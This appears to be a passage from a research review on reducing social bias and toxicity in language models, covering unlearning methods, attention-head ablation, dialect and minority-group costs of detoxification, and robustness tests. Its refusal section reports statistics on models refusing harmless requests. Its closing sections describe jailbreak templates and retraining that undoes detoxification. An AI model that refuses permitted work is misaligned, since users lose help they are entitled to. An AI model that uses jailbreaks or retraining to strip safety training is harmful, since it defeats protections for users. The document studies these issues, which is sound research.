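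Dige and colleagues report that the task vector reduced Llama 2's bias score by 11.8%. This figure understates the improvement because the ideal score is 50, not 0. The excess over 50 fell by almost half, from 16.7 points to 8.8. A later version of the study, *Can Machine Unlearning Reduce Social Bias in Language Models?* (Dige, Arneja and colleagues, 2024), reports reductions of 25.5% on Llama 2 and up to 40% on OPT models.

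### How BiasUnlearn works

Neither PCGU nor the task vector has a way to notice that it has gone too far. BiasUnlearn does, and it handles gender, profession, race and religion in a single training run. It trains a small set of additional weights, a technique known as LoRA, and leaves the original ones frozen. Liu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Put stereotyped texts in the forget set and their anti-stereotyped counterparts in the retain set, keeping track of which kind of bias each text concerns.
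2. Copy a small portion of the anti-stereotypes into the forget set as well.
3. At each step, draw 4 texts from the forget set and 28 from the retain set. Apply the NPO loss to the first group and the ordinary training loss to the second.
4. Add a KL term that keeps the model close to the original on text unrelated to stereotypes.
5. Measure the stereotype score on held-back examples. If it falls below 50 for one kind of bias, swap the forget and retain sets for that kind and continue.
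6. Stop when the scores for all four kinds are close to 50.

The combined loss is

0.4 · L_NPO + 0.4 · L_retain + 0.2 · L_KL

In step 2, the model unlearns some of the same text that it is learning. The two effects partly cancel out, which slows the movement towards a reversed bias. After the swap in step 5, the model unlearns anti-stereotypes and learns stereotypes until the balance returns.

To see what each part contributes, Liu and colleagues removed one at a time and trained GPT-2 large for 1,000 steps:

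| Version | SS | LMS |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 53.73 | 92.95 |
| No training on the retain set | 47.56 | 57.72 |
| No KL term | 43.14 | 88.22 |
| No anti-stereotypes in the forget set | 44.72 | 86.84 |

Training on the retain set matters most. Without it, the model's LMS was close to 50, the score for guessing, so it could hardly tell meaningful sentences from unrelated ones. Removing either the KL term or the mixed-in anti-stereotypes reversed the bias. The comparison doesn't include a version without swapping, so it doesn't show how much swapping helps.

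The swaps also depend on a very small sample. Liu and colleagues held back 50 examples for each kind of bias, so each example moves the score by 2 points. A model with a true score of 55 would score below 50 about one time in five, and the swap would then train it towards more stereotypes until a later check corrected the mistake. A larger held-back set would be an easy improvement. Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the direction of the KL term in the released code, because the paper's formula puts the new model first but its explanation describes the opposite direction, which Quark uses.

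### What BiasUnlearn achieves

Liu and colleagues compared BiasUnlearn with several methods, including BiasEdit and plain training on anti-stereotypes. BiasEdit, also from 2025, trains small "editor" networks that calculate changes to selected weights. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) explain in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* that BiasEdit's debiasing loss is symmetric, so it aims for equal probabilities from the start. A second loss is meant to preserve predictions on neutral text.

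| Method | Llama 3 8B: SS | Change in LMS | Mistral 7B: SS | Change in LMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.69 | – | 65.19 | – |
| Plain training on anti-stereotypes | 55.18 | +4.32 | 47.56 | +1.69 |
| BiasEdit | 45.20 | −26.07 | 45.93 | −13.56 |
| BiasUnlearn | 51.71 | −0.40 | 49.92 | −1.42 |

BiasUnlearn came closest to 50 on both models and barely affected language modelling. BiasEdit overshot and severely damaged it, though Liu and colleagues used BiasEdit's published settings, and more tuning might have improved its results. BiasUnlearn's average is not the result of large opposite biases cancelling out across the four categories. On Llama, the gender score fell from 75.29 to 54.69, and the profession, race and religion scores all ended between 49.9 and 52.5.

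However, Liu and colleagues used StereoSet for both training and testing. They trained on its test set and tested on its development set. Nadeem and colleagues had deliberately provided no training set, because training on StereoSet defeats its purpose. They put different groups and professions in the two sets, so the test covers ones that were not in BiasUnlearn's training data. But the items in both sets have the same format and came from the same crowdsourcing project. The table suggests how much this similarity helps, since plain training on anti-stereotypes brought Mistral within 2.5 points of 50 and raised its LMS.

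The two methods differ more clearly on CrowS-Pairs. Plain training raised Mistral's religion score slightly, from 69.52 to 71.43, while BiasUnlearn lowered it to 51.43. But Liu and colleagues used a different saved version of each model for CrowS-Pairs than for StereoSet. If they chose the CrowS-Pairs version by its score on that test, the result shows that a good version exists, but it doesn't show that a developer who trained on StereoSet would have found it.

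Their tests on generated text are more convincing because they used the same version as for StereoSet. On the CEB benchmark, GPT-4 judged whether continuations by the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B were biased. After BiasUnlearn, the biased share fell from 0.50 to 0.25 for gender, from 0.42 to 0.26 for race and from 0.52 to 0.30 for religion. The effect was smaller in conversations, where the share for gender barely changed (0.22 to 0.21).

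Liu and colleagues also argue that the model can still recognise biased text after unlearning, which would be useful for moderation, but their evidence is thin. When Llama had to classify text as biased or not, its score for gender was 0.50 before unlearning and 0.51 after. Guessing would score about as well on a balanced test, so the model had little ability to recognise gender bias even before unlearning.

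BiasUnlearn's additional weights also work on related models. Liu and colleagues trained them on the plain versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then added them to the instruction-trained versions without further training:

| Instruction-trained model | Original SS | Trained directly | Weights transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.04 | 48.42 | 50.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.23 | 49.18 | 53.61 |

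Conversation quality on MT-Bench, as scored by a larger Llama model, changed little. With the transferred weights, the score fell from 7.83 to 7.71 for Llama and rose from 6.60 to 6.76 for Mistral.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models acquire stereotypes in pretraining and keep them through later training. They also suggest that if a developer debiases a plain model, models fine-tuned from it will be essentially unbiased too. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they added the weights after instruction training, not before. Gadhia and colleagues' results for OLMo 3 give reason to doubt the suggestion, since every later stage of training changed how often that model wrote about women.

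### What happens to the other biases

Chand and colleagues measured how targeting one kind of bias affects the others, whereas many debiasing studies measure only the one kind they target. They applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights, targeting gender, profession, race and religion in turn. They evaluated each of the resulting 160 experiments on all four kinds of bias using StereoSet's next-sentence items.

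Apart from BiasEdit, the methods leave the weights unchanged:

- *Logit steering* finds a direction for a bias by comparing the model's representations of phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then removes that direction from one late layer.
- *Activation patching*, as Chand and colleagues use the term, removes the same direction from the last five layers.
- *Prompt debiasing* puts an instruction to avoid the stereotype before the text.

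ICAT for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. For the other kinds of bias, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of the measurements. Some side effects were beneficial, but the average changes were mostly negative. Targeting race lowered ICAT by 1.70 points for race and by 3.20 for profession. Targeting profession lowered ICAT for profession by 3.16.

A fall in ICAT can mean more bias, less coherent language or both. Chand and colleagues found that coherence, measured by LMS, fell in seven of the ten models when averaged over all methods and targets, generally most in the smaller ones. They also found that reducing one kind of stereotype sometimes increased others. One BiasEdit run greatly reduced a bias it did not target, but LMS fell by more than 20%.

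BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score (SS) most often, in 72.5% of its runs, but its results varied the most. Prompting lowered it in 45% of runs, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. These counts treat any reduction in SS as a success, even one that takes the score below 50 and reverses the bias.

The figures probably overstate how hard debiasing is. Chand and colleagues used one strength for both steering methods. For BiasEdit, they edited the layer at the same relative depth in every model, although earlier work had found that the best layer varies. Seven of the ten models had no instruction training, so there was little reason to expect them to follow a debiasing prompt. Religion showed the largest side effects in both directions, but it had only 78 items, so one changed answer shifts its stereotype score by 1.3 points.

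A method that succeeds on its target can still do harm elsewhere, which a single score won't show. Chand and colleagues attribute this harm to overlapping representations. Training text often mentions religion together with ethnicity, gender and occupation, so changing a model's representation of one affects the others.

They didn't test BiasUnlearn, which avoids part of the problem by treating four kinds of bias together and correcting each one separately when the debiasing overshoots. That doesn't protect against changes in biases outside the training data, such as those about age or disability. A direct test would leave one of StereoSet's four categories out of both the training data and the swapping checks, then measure whether that category's score moved away from 50.

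### Do stereotypes sit in a few attention heads?

If a small number of components produced a model's stereotypes, a developer could switch them off and leave the rest alone. Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, claim to have found such components among the attention heads. Their method makes a bias stronger in order to locate it:

1. Have a language model write 500 short paragraphs that express one stereotype, such as always being late, about people from an unnamed country.
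2. Add a new token to the target model and train only that token on the paragraphs. The token then stands for a country whose people are always late.
3. Ask questions about people from this invented country and calculate how much each attention head favours the stereotyped answer over a neutral one.
4. Set the output of the highest-ranking heads to zero.

The heads do carry the artificial stereotype. When Islam and colleagues copied the activity of 30 of them into the original Llama 3.2 3B, its stereotype rating rose from 1.34 to 1.82, close to the 2.00 of the model with the trained token. (A larger model gave the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3.)

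The evidence about existing stereotypes of real countries is weaker. BiasGym's best results combine the removal of heads with a prompt against stereotypes. On Llama 3.2 3B, the rating fell to 0.38 with both and to 0.62 with the prompt alone. In a separate test without the prompt, Islam and colleagues removed 12 heads that only the artificial token had helped them find, and compared this with removing 12 at random:

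| Model | Original | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.34 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.82 |

Removing the selected heads had more effect than removing random heads in every model, so the method does identify relevant heads. But removing random heads had 30% to 77% as much effect, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from disrupting the model in general. For Qwen3 and Mistral, Islam and colleagues removed up to 180 heads when they combined several stereotypes, because the ratings kept improving. Removing 30 heads lowered MMLU scores by up to 5 percentage points, with the largest loss in the smallest model.

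BiasGym also has a version that adds a vector to the model's representations during generation instead of removing heads. It left MMLU scores unchanged and brought Llama 3 8B's StereoSet scores for gender, race and religion to between 50.2 and 51.5. Like BiasUnlearn, it was trained on one part of StereoSet and tested on another.

D'Souza looked for the source of stereotypes and found no small group of neurons that controls them. D'Souza trained a classifier to tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences by the activity of the attention heads, and it reached 80% accuracy on Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5% of the neurons from the classifier's input reduced its accuracy to chance. But switching off the most important neurons in the model itself lowered the model's stereotype score only from 58.22 to 57.68.

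The two studies selected components differently. Islam and colleagues chose heads that pushed the output towards a stereotyped answer, whereas D'Souza chose neurons that helped a classifier recognise one. A model does not necessarily use everything a classifier can detect. D'Souza suggests that the information also reaches the output by other routes. In the smallest GPT-2, a classifier could pick out the stereotyped sentence of a pair 73% of the time from the word embeddings alone, before any attention head had processed them.

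## What detoxification costs in capability and coverage

Recent detoxification methods hardly lower a model's scores on knowledge tests, but those tests can miss serious damage. Two studies from 2021 found that detoxified models became disproportionately worse at African American English and at text about minorities. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either test on current models. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones, and the rate varies greatly.

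### What each test can miss

Researchers mostly use five kinds of test, and a damaged model can pass any one of them:

- *Perplexity of the model's output*, scored by a larger model, detects gibberish. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it scores well.
- *Perplexity on held-out text* shows whether the model still predicts human writing, but only of the kind tested. WikiText, the usual choice, contains encyclopedia articles and says little about slang or dialect.
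- *Diversity measures* such as Dist-2, which counts distinct two-word sequences, detect repetition. Random words would score very well.
- *Knowledge tests* such as MMLU ask the model to choose between given answers, so they don't test its writing.
- *Human raters* notice most faults, but they see only a few hundred outputs, all from prompts that the researchers chose.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, ran several of these tests on the same models. They compared DExperts with two methods that fine-tune a model on specially prepared text, UNIDETOX and their own HSPD:

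| Version of Llama 2 7B | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output | Dist-2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 7.46 | 0.41 | 40.89% |
| DExperts | 0.45 | 10.57 | 0.40 | 37.75% |
| UNIDETOX | 0.28 | 7.04 | 0.22 | 38.67% |
| HSPD | 0.16 | 18.42 | 0.21 | 38.60% |

UNIDETOX slightly lowered the perplexity of the model's output, but the output contained only about half as many distinct two-word sequences for its length, so the lower perplexity probably came from repetition. DExperts kept the text varied but lowered the MMLU score the most. HSPD and UNIDETOX had almost the same MMLU score, although the perplexity of HSPD's output was more than twice as high.

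### African American English and mentions of minorities

A model can also get much worse at one kind of text while its average performance barely changes. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) looked for this in GPT-2 medium in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English (AAE), on equivalents of those tweets in what they call White-aligned English (WAE), and on another set of harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

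"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" (Xu et al., 2021) tested DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic. Filtering doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the paper reports perplexity only for the other three methods. All three raised perplexity on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English (WAE), and raised it more on tweets in African American English and on tweets that mentioned minorities. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on WAE tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities.

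The perplexity gap between African American English (AAE) and White-aligned English (WAE) grew with the strength of detoxification. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. With GeDi at high strength, the ratio reached almost 400, so the model assigned a typical AAE token about 1/400 of the probability it assigned a typical WAE token.

GeDi's formula helps explain this rapid growth because it raises the estimated chance that the text is clean to the power ω, the strength setting. If that chance is half as large for an AAE word as for its WAE equivalent, then before rescaling, the AAE word's probability falls relative to the WAE word's by a factor of 2 at ω = 1 and 32 at ω = 5.

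Perplexity can exaggerate the practical damage because a few words to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate the average. At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexity was close to infinite, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison. Some of the increase in perplexity probably came from training on website comments and testing on tweets.

However, human ratings of generated text showed a similar pattern. For 50 prompts in each dialect, crowdworkers compared each method's continuations with plain GPT-2's. All the methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations were consistently worse after AAE prompts, especially at staying on topic. Raters preferred GeDi's continuation for topicality half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts.

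Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. All four methods learned from comments that crowdworkers had marked as toxic or harmless, and crowdworkers who don't know AAE often mistake it for abuse. Even when every label is correct, mentions of minorities become associated with toxicity because so much abuse is aimed at minorities. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Then 40% of the comments containing the word are toxic, and a classifier learns to treat it as a sign of toxicity although most of its uses are harmless.

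DAPT trains on the comments marked harmless, which contain too little African American English and too few mentions of minorities. The other methods steer away from whatever their classifier has learned to associate with toxicity. Quark could have the same problem, since its reward came from Perspective, which has similar biases.

### Filtered training data and false alarms

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found related losses with other methods and a larger model. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained it again from scratch without the documents that scored above a chosen Perspective threshold. They also tried PPLM and a test-time filter, which draws up to four outputs and stops at the first that a separate classifier rates as clean.

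Stricter filtering of the training data made the model less toxic but worse at predicting text. Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better:

| Training data | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Loss on clean documents | Loss on toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
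| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Detoxification is partly meant to raise a model's loss on toxic documents. But with the strictest filter, the model's overall loss rose to about that of an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a language-modelling test, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters still judged its text nearly as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as before, with differences of at most 4 percentage points.

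Welbl and colleagues compared the losses for different groups. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the original model predicted text about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for text about women. Among ethnic groups, it raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. It also raised the loss more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, which the original model already predicted better.

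A small difference in loss doesn't prove that a method treats groups equally. Welbl and colleagues showed that if a test-time filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token can rise by no more than

−ln(ε) / n

where n is the length of the text in tokens. Take a filter that always accepts other texts but accepts a text about women only 1% of the time. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most ln(100)/100, or 0.046, and perplexity by less than 5%. Yet compared with other texts, the system would produce texts about women a hundred times less often. Their own test-time filter raised the loss by between 0.09 and 0.13 for every group they measured, which looks fair but leaves plenty of room for this kind of bias.

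The study also checked Perspective's scores against human judgment, with at least three raters per output. Raters confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity. But Perspective greatly overstated how many of the outputs scoring above 0.75 were toxic, and the gap widened as detoxification got stronger. After the strongest interventions, raters judged most of these outputs non-toxic. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Further training to lower the score might therefore remove harmless mentions of gay people but little actual abuse.

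Perspective's comparison of the two dialects was also misleading. With the strictest filter, toxicity probability was 0.22 after AAE prompts and 0.14 after WAE prompts. Human raters gave the outputs average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples per dialect.

### Newer evidence on coverage

The closest recent studies test the filters and scorers used in detoxification rather than comparing models before and after it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four training-data filters and three guard models on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences with transgender terms and 21.5% of those with cisgender terms. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. These rates are high because they cover only sentences that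 at least one of the filters had already flagged.

Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guard models. These percentages probably overstate the error rate in ordinary text, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. A guard model is otherwise a sensible replacement for Perspective, but a developer who uses one as a reward could repeat the problem Xu and colleagues found.

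Reward models, which score answers during preference training, also have trouble with AAE. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used rules to convert a standard set of prompts and answers into AAE and tested 17 reward models on both versions. All 17 were less accurate at picking the better answer in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and all gave higher scores to the mainstream version of an answer. But on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models gave higher scores to mainstream English, nine gave higher scores to AAE, and two showed no significant difference. Some of the bias in the main test may therefore come from awkward machine conversion, although the human-written texts had to be scored without prompts, which may also have affected the result.

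*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports a contrary result from comparing the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version on AAE prompts. Accuracy differed by only about 1%, but the uncensored model simplified its explanations more in response to AAE. Safety training may therefore reduce differences in how a model treats dialects. This is indirect evidence about detoxification, because safety training covers much more than toxicity.

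The 2021 perplexity test would be easy to repeat because it needs only the model weights from before and after detoxification and a set of paired tweets. It doesn't require generating text or scoring toxicity.

### Why stable MMLU scores don't settle the matter

The most reassuring recent figures come from Sepahvand and colleagues, who ran MMLU on Gemma 2B before and after five methods:

| Original | REPO | DPO | NPO | Circuit breakers | RMU |
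|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.418 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.423 | 0.418 | 0.411 |

No method lowered the score by more than 0.7 percentage points. This rules out a collapse in general knowledge, but smaller losses would be hard to detect because Gemma 2B scored poorly to begin with. Guessing alone scores 0.25, so a model that knew 22% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 0.418. If detoxification destroyed a tenth of that knowledge, the score would fall by only 1.7 points. Sepahvand and colleagues left out the smaller GPT-2 models because they scored so close to chance.

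A stronger model would make MMLU more sensitive, but MMLU still wouldn't test writing. After RMU training, a model's output on toxic prompts was largely unintelligible, yet its MMLU score was almost unchanged. MMLU also doesn't test whether a model understands a tweet in African American English or will answer a harmless question about Judaism.

### Refusing harmless requests

GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, so early detoxification studies didn't have to consider refusals. A chatbot can lower its toxicity score by declining to answer, and it may decline harmless requests too. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured this in 21 open models, the newest from about the beginning of 2025. One of their benchmarks, OR-Bench, contains harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, along with some that really are harmful:

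| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across all models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Qwen did well on both and Airavata did badly on both, so frequent refusals are neither necessary for safety nor a sign of it. Two judge models agreed closely on refusals but much less on which answers were unsafe.

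Mentions of minorities trigger refusals much as they trigger toxicity classifiers. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Al Hasan and Biswas compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides safety training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, isolated one possible cause, the wording of the refusals used in training. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the sample answers declined the harmful ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with harmless lookalikes from XSTest, such as questions about killing a computer process, and harmful requests from AdvBench:

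| Sample answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Reason, then refusal | 60% | 2% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 3% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% |

The usual format, a stock refusal followed by an explanation, was the worst for harmless requests. Kim and Kim suggest that a stock phrase trains the model to react to alarming words, while an explanation trains it to respond to the meaning. Explanations alone were slightly less safe on a second set of harmful requests, where the model complied with 6%, compared with 2% for the usual format. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using one fixed refusal to replace harmful answers, as Yao and colleagues proposed for gradient ascent.

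The difference barely showed up in knowledge tests. The average over MMLU and five other benchmarks was 54.08 with the usual format and 53.25 with reasons alone, so the model that refused most of the harmless requests scored slightly higher. Refusal benchmarks are limited too. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that they mostly score each prompt separately, so they don't show whether a model that answers a question would refuse a harmless rewording of it.

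### Changing the training data instead

Developers can also try to remove toxicity before the model learns it, most simply by filtering the training data, but what this removes depends on the filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to web text that mentions real people. A widely used list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Perspective removed nearly the same share for every group, between 0.11% and 0.13%. Two filters designed to select high-quality text removed far more, and they removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. One of them removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women.

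HSPD, the method from Shao and colleagues, rewrites toxic text instead of deleting it:

1. Fine-tune a small language model on a collection of hate speech.
2. Ask a larger model to rewrite each hateful text without the abuse. At every token, compare the two models' predictions and lower the logits of the words that the hateful model favours most. The more the predictions differ, the more words are affected and the larger the reduction.
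3. Sample several rewrites and keep the one with the highest value of ½ · (1 − toxicity) + ½ · similarity to the original text.
4. Fine-tune the target model on the chosen rewrites.

On GPT-2 XL, toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18. Most of this drop came from lowering the logits, since rewriting with the prompt alone only reduced the probability to 0.48. Toxicity probability also fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on prompts about disability, a subject missing from the rewritten texts. However, the generated text became less varied, with Dist-2 falling from 0.43 to 0.22.

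Shao and colleagues present HSPD as a way to remove toxicity at its source, but they tested it by fine-tuning models that had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained only on rewritten text would behave. They also used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to grade the final models. Rewriting might preserve text about minorities that a filter would delete, but checking this would take a group-by-group comparison like Welbl and colleagues'.

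Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue instead for including some toxic text in pretraining so that toxicity is easier to remove later. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones, and suppressing one concept disturbs the others. In a toy network, adding more data about a rare concept made its direction more distinct.

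To test the idea on a language model, they trained versions of OLMo 1B on the same amount of C4 text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several detoxification methods, including steering, which shifts the output of 30 attention heads during generation. Toxicity is the Perspective score from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text:

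| Pretraining data | Detoxification | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
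| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The model trained on some 4chan text was initially more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after weak steering or DPO, at nearly the same loss. The advantage is less clear with heavier steering. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues had also used ToxiGen to identify the attention heads that represent toxicity, which may explain the larger gain on ToxiGen. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered model more toxic again.

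Welbl and colleagues had found a related effect. After they applied their strictest filter, the F1 score of a toxicity classifier built on the model's representations fell from 0.78 to 0.73. A model trained on little abusive text seems to be worse at recognising it, and therefore harder to steer away from it.

The 4chan experiment used a small model and two training runs for each mixture. The MMLU scores, 31% to 33%, are too close to guessing to show whether the toxic text affected general knowledge. The best proportion for a larger model could be very different from 10%. The approach also depends on the later detoxification staying in place, because without it the model would be more toxic than if the developer had used clean data from the start.

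## Testing against adversarial prompts and retraining

Detoxification often fails when someone tries to undo it. In a 2026 comparison of five methods on two small models, further training on ten toxic examples raised toxicity in nine of the ten combinations of method and model. How robust a method needs to be depends on the adversary's access. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try harder prompts. Someone with a copy of the weights can also run an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful outputs, or retrain the model. A developer can also accidentally reverse unlearning by storing the weights at lower precision to save memory.

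### Harder prompts

RealToxicityPrompts has a "challenging" subset of 1,225 prompts. Each prompt led all five of Gehman and colleagues' original models to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more, and 327 of them also did so with every detoxified version of GPT-2. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), a detoxification paper, still uses about 1,199 of these prompts, along with some 1,500 from a newer collection. The subset was selected using models released between 2018 and 2020, so it is a hard test for GPT-2, but a current model may have quite different weaknesses.

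Hateful text often contains no rude words, so a method that mainly suppresses swearing may not affect it. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half hateful and half harmless. Of all the statements, 98.2% contain no slurs or swearwords. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed that 94.5% of the toxic statements were hate speech.

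Surana and colleagues used ToxiGen in their replication of DExperts on GPT-2 small. On ordinary prompts, 95.8% of the plain model's continuations scored below 0.5 on Perspective. With DExperts, the share was 100% on ordinary prompts and 98.5% on ToxiGen prompts. They call this difference a robustness gap, but they didn't run plain GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so 98.5% could mean that DExperts achieved nothing against implicit hate, if the plain model's share was the same, or that it removed most of the toxic output, if the plain model's share was 90%.

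DExperts' perfect score on ordinary prompts may also be misleading. In the original experiment, which used a larger GPT-2, DExperts generated 25 continuations per prompt. At least one was toxic for 12.8% of prompts, so at least 0.5% of all continuations were toxic. Surana and colleagues generated only one continuation per prompt, and a modest sample could contain no toxic ones by chance.

DExperts makes generation about ten times slower even on ordinary prompts. On ToxiGen, the time per continuation rose further, from 2.0 to 3.2 seconds. Output length is a simpler explanation for this increase than prompt difficulty, which Surana and colleagues propose. They allowed 30 tokens on ToxiGen and 20 on ordinary prompts, which alone would raise the time to about 3.0 seconds.

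### Can the scorer recognise implicit hate?

A score of 98.5% means little if Perspective misses the kind of hate that ToxiGen is meant to provoke. Hartvigsen and colleagues give examples that fooled one or more of five classifiers, including Perspective. Among them are a claim that a group had been bred for sport and entertainment, which was missed, and a sentence condemning child abuse, racism and sexism, which was wrongly flagged as toxic.

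Perspective detects some of the toxic text that ToxiGen prompts provoke. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and Zou, it rated 34% to 40% of the outputs of four untreated instruction-trained models as toxic. But those scores don't measure how much toxic text it missed. Guard models may not solve this problem, since Surana and colleagues cite research in which ShieldGemma and Llama Guard often classified hateful metaphors as harmless.

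General-purpose models look more promising. When Zhang, Jiang and Zou asked models to classify statements from ToxiGen, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B missed none of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. The older Llama 2 7B chat model wrongly flagged 46%. The result for Llama 3.1 may overstate its accuracy, because its answers matched the toxic labels more often than those of Hartvigsen and colleagues' annotators did. ToxiGen has been public since 2022, so the model may have been trained on it. Anyone who plans to use such a model as a classifier should first test it on newly written examples.

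### Engineered and multilingual prompts

In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) built a test set, TET, from prompts that people had used to get toxic replies from chatbots in real conversations. They had five open models answer 6,571 such prompts and kept those whose answers ranked highest on Perspective's six scales.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the average toxicity of Zephyr 7B's answers was 53.9 on TET and 18.5 on a selection of ToxiGen prompts that were about as toxic as TET's. For ChatGPT 3.5, the scores were 24.4 and 5.3. Zephyr was one of the five models used to choose the TET prompts, so its score on TET is biased upwards. ChatGPT 3.5's result is better evidence that TET is the harder test, because that model wasn't used to choose the prompts.

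Many TET prompts are jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Their effect varies greatly between models. On TET as a whole, ChatGPT 3.5 was less toxic than Orca 2 7B, which had a toxicity score of 41.8. On 97 prompts that followed one jailbreak template, ChatGPT 3.5 scored 58.3 and Orca 25.8. A test with a single jailbreak could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

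Safety training also relies mostly on English. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) collected 425,000 prompts in 17 languages for *PolygloToxicityPrompts* and tested 62 models on a sample of them. The prompts average about 400 tokens, compared with 12 in RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity tended to be higher in languages with less training text, though the differences were often small. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average toxicity was 0.197 in the languages with the most training text and 0.216 in those with the least. For the 7-billion-weight version of BLOOMZ, a multilingual open model, it was 0.182 and 0.222. Some of these differences may come from Perspective, whose accuracy also varies by language.

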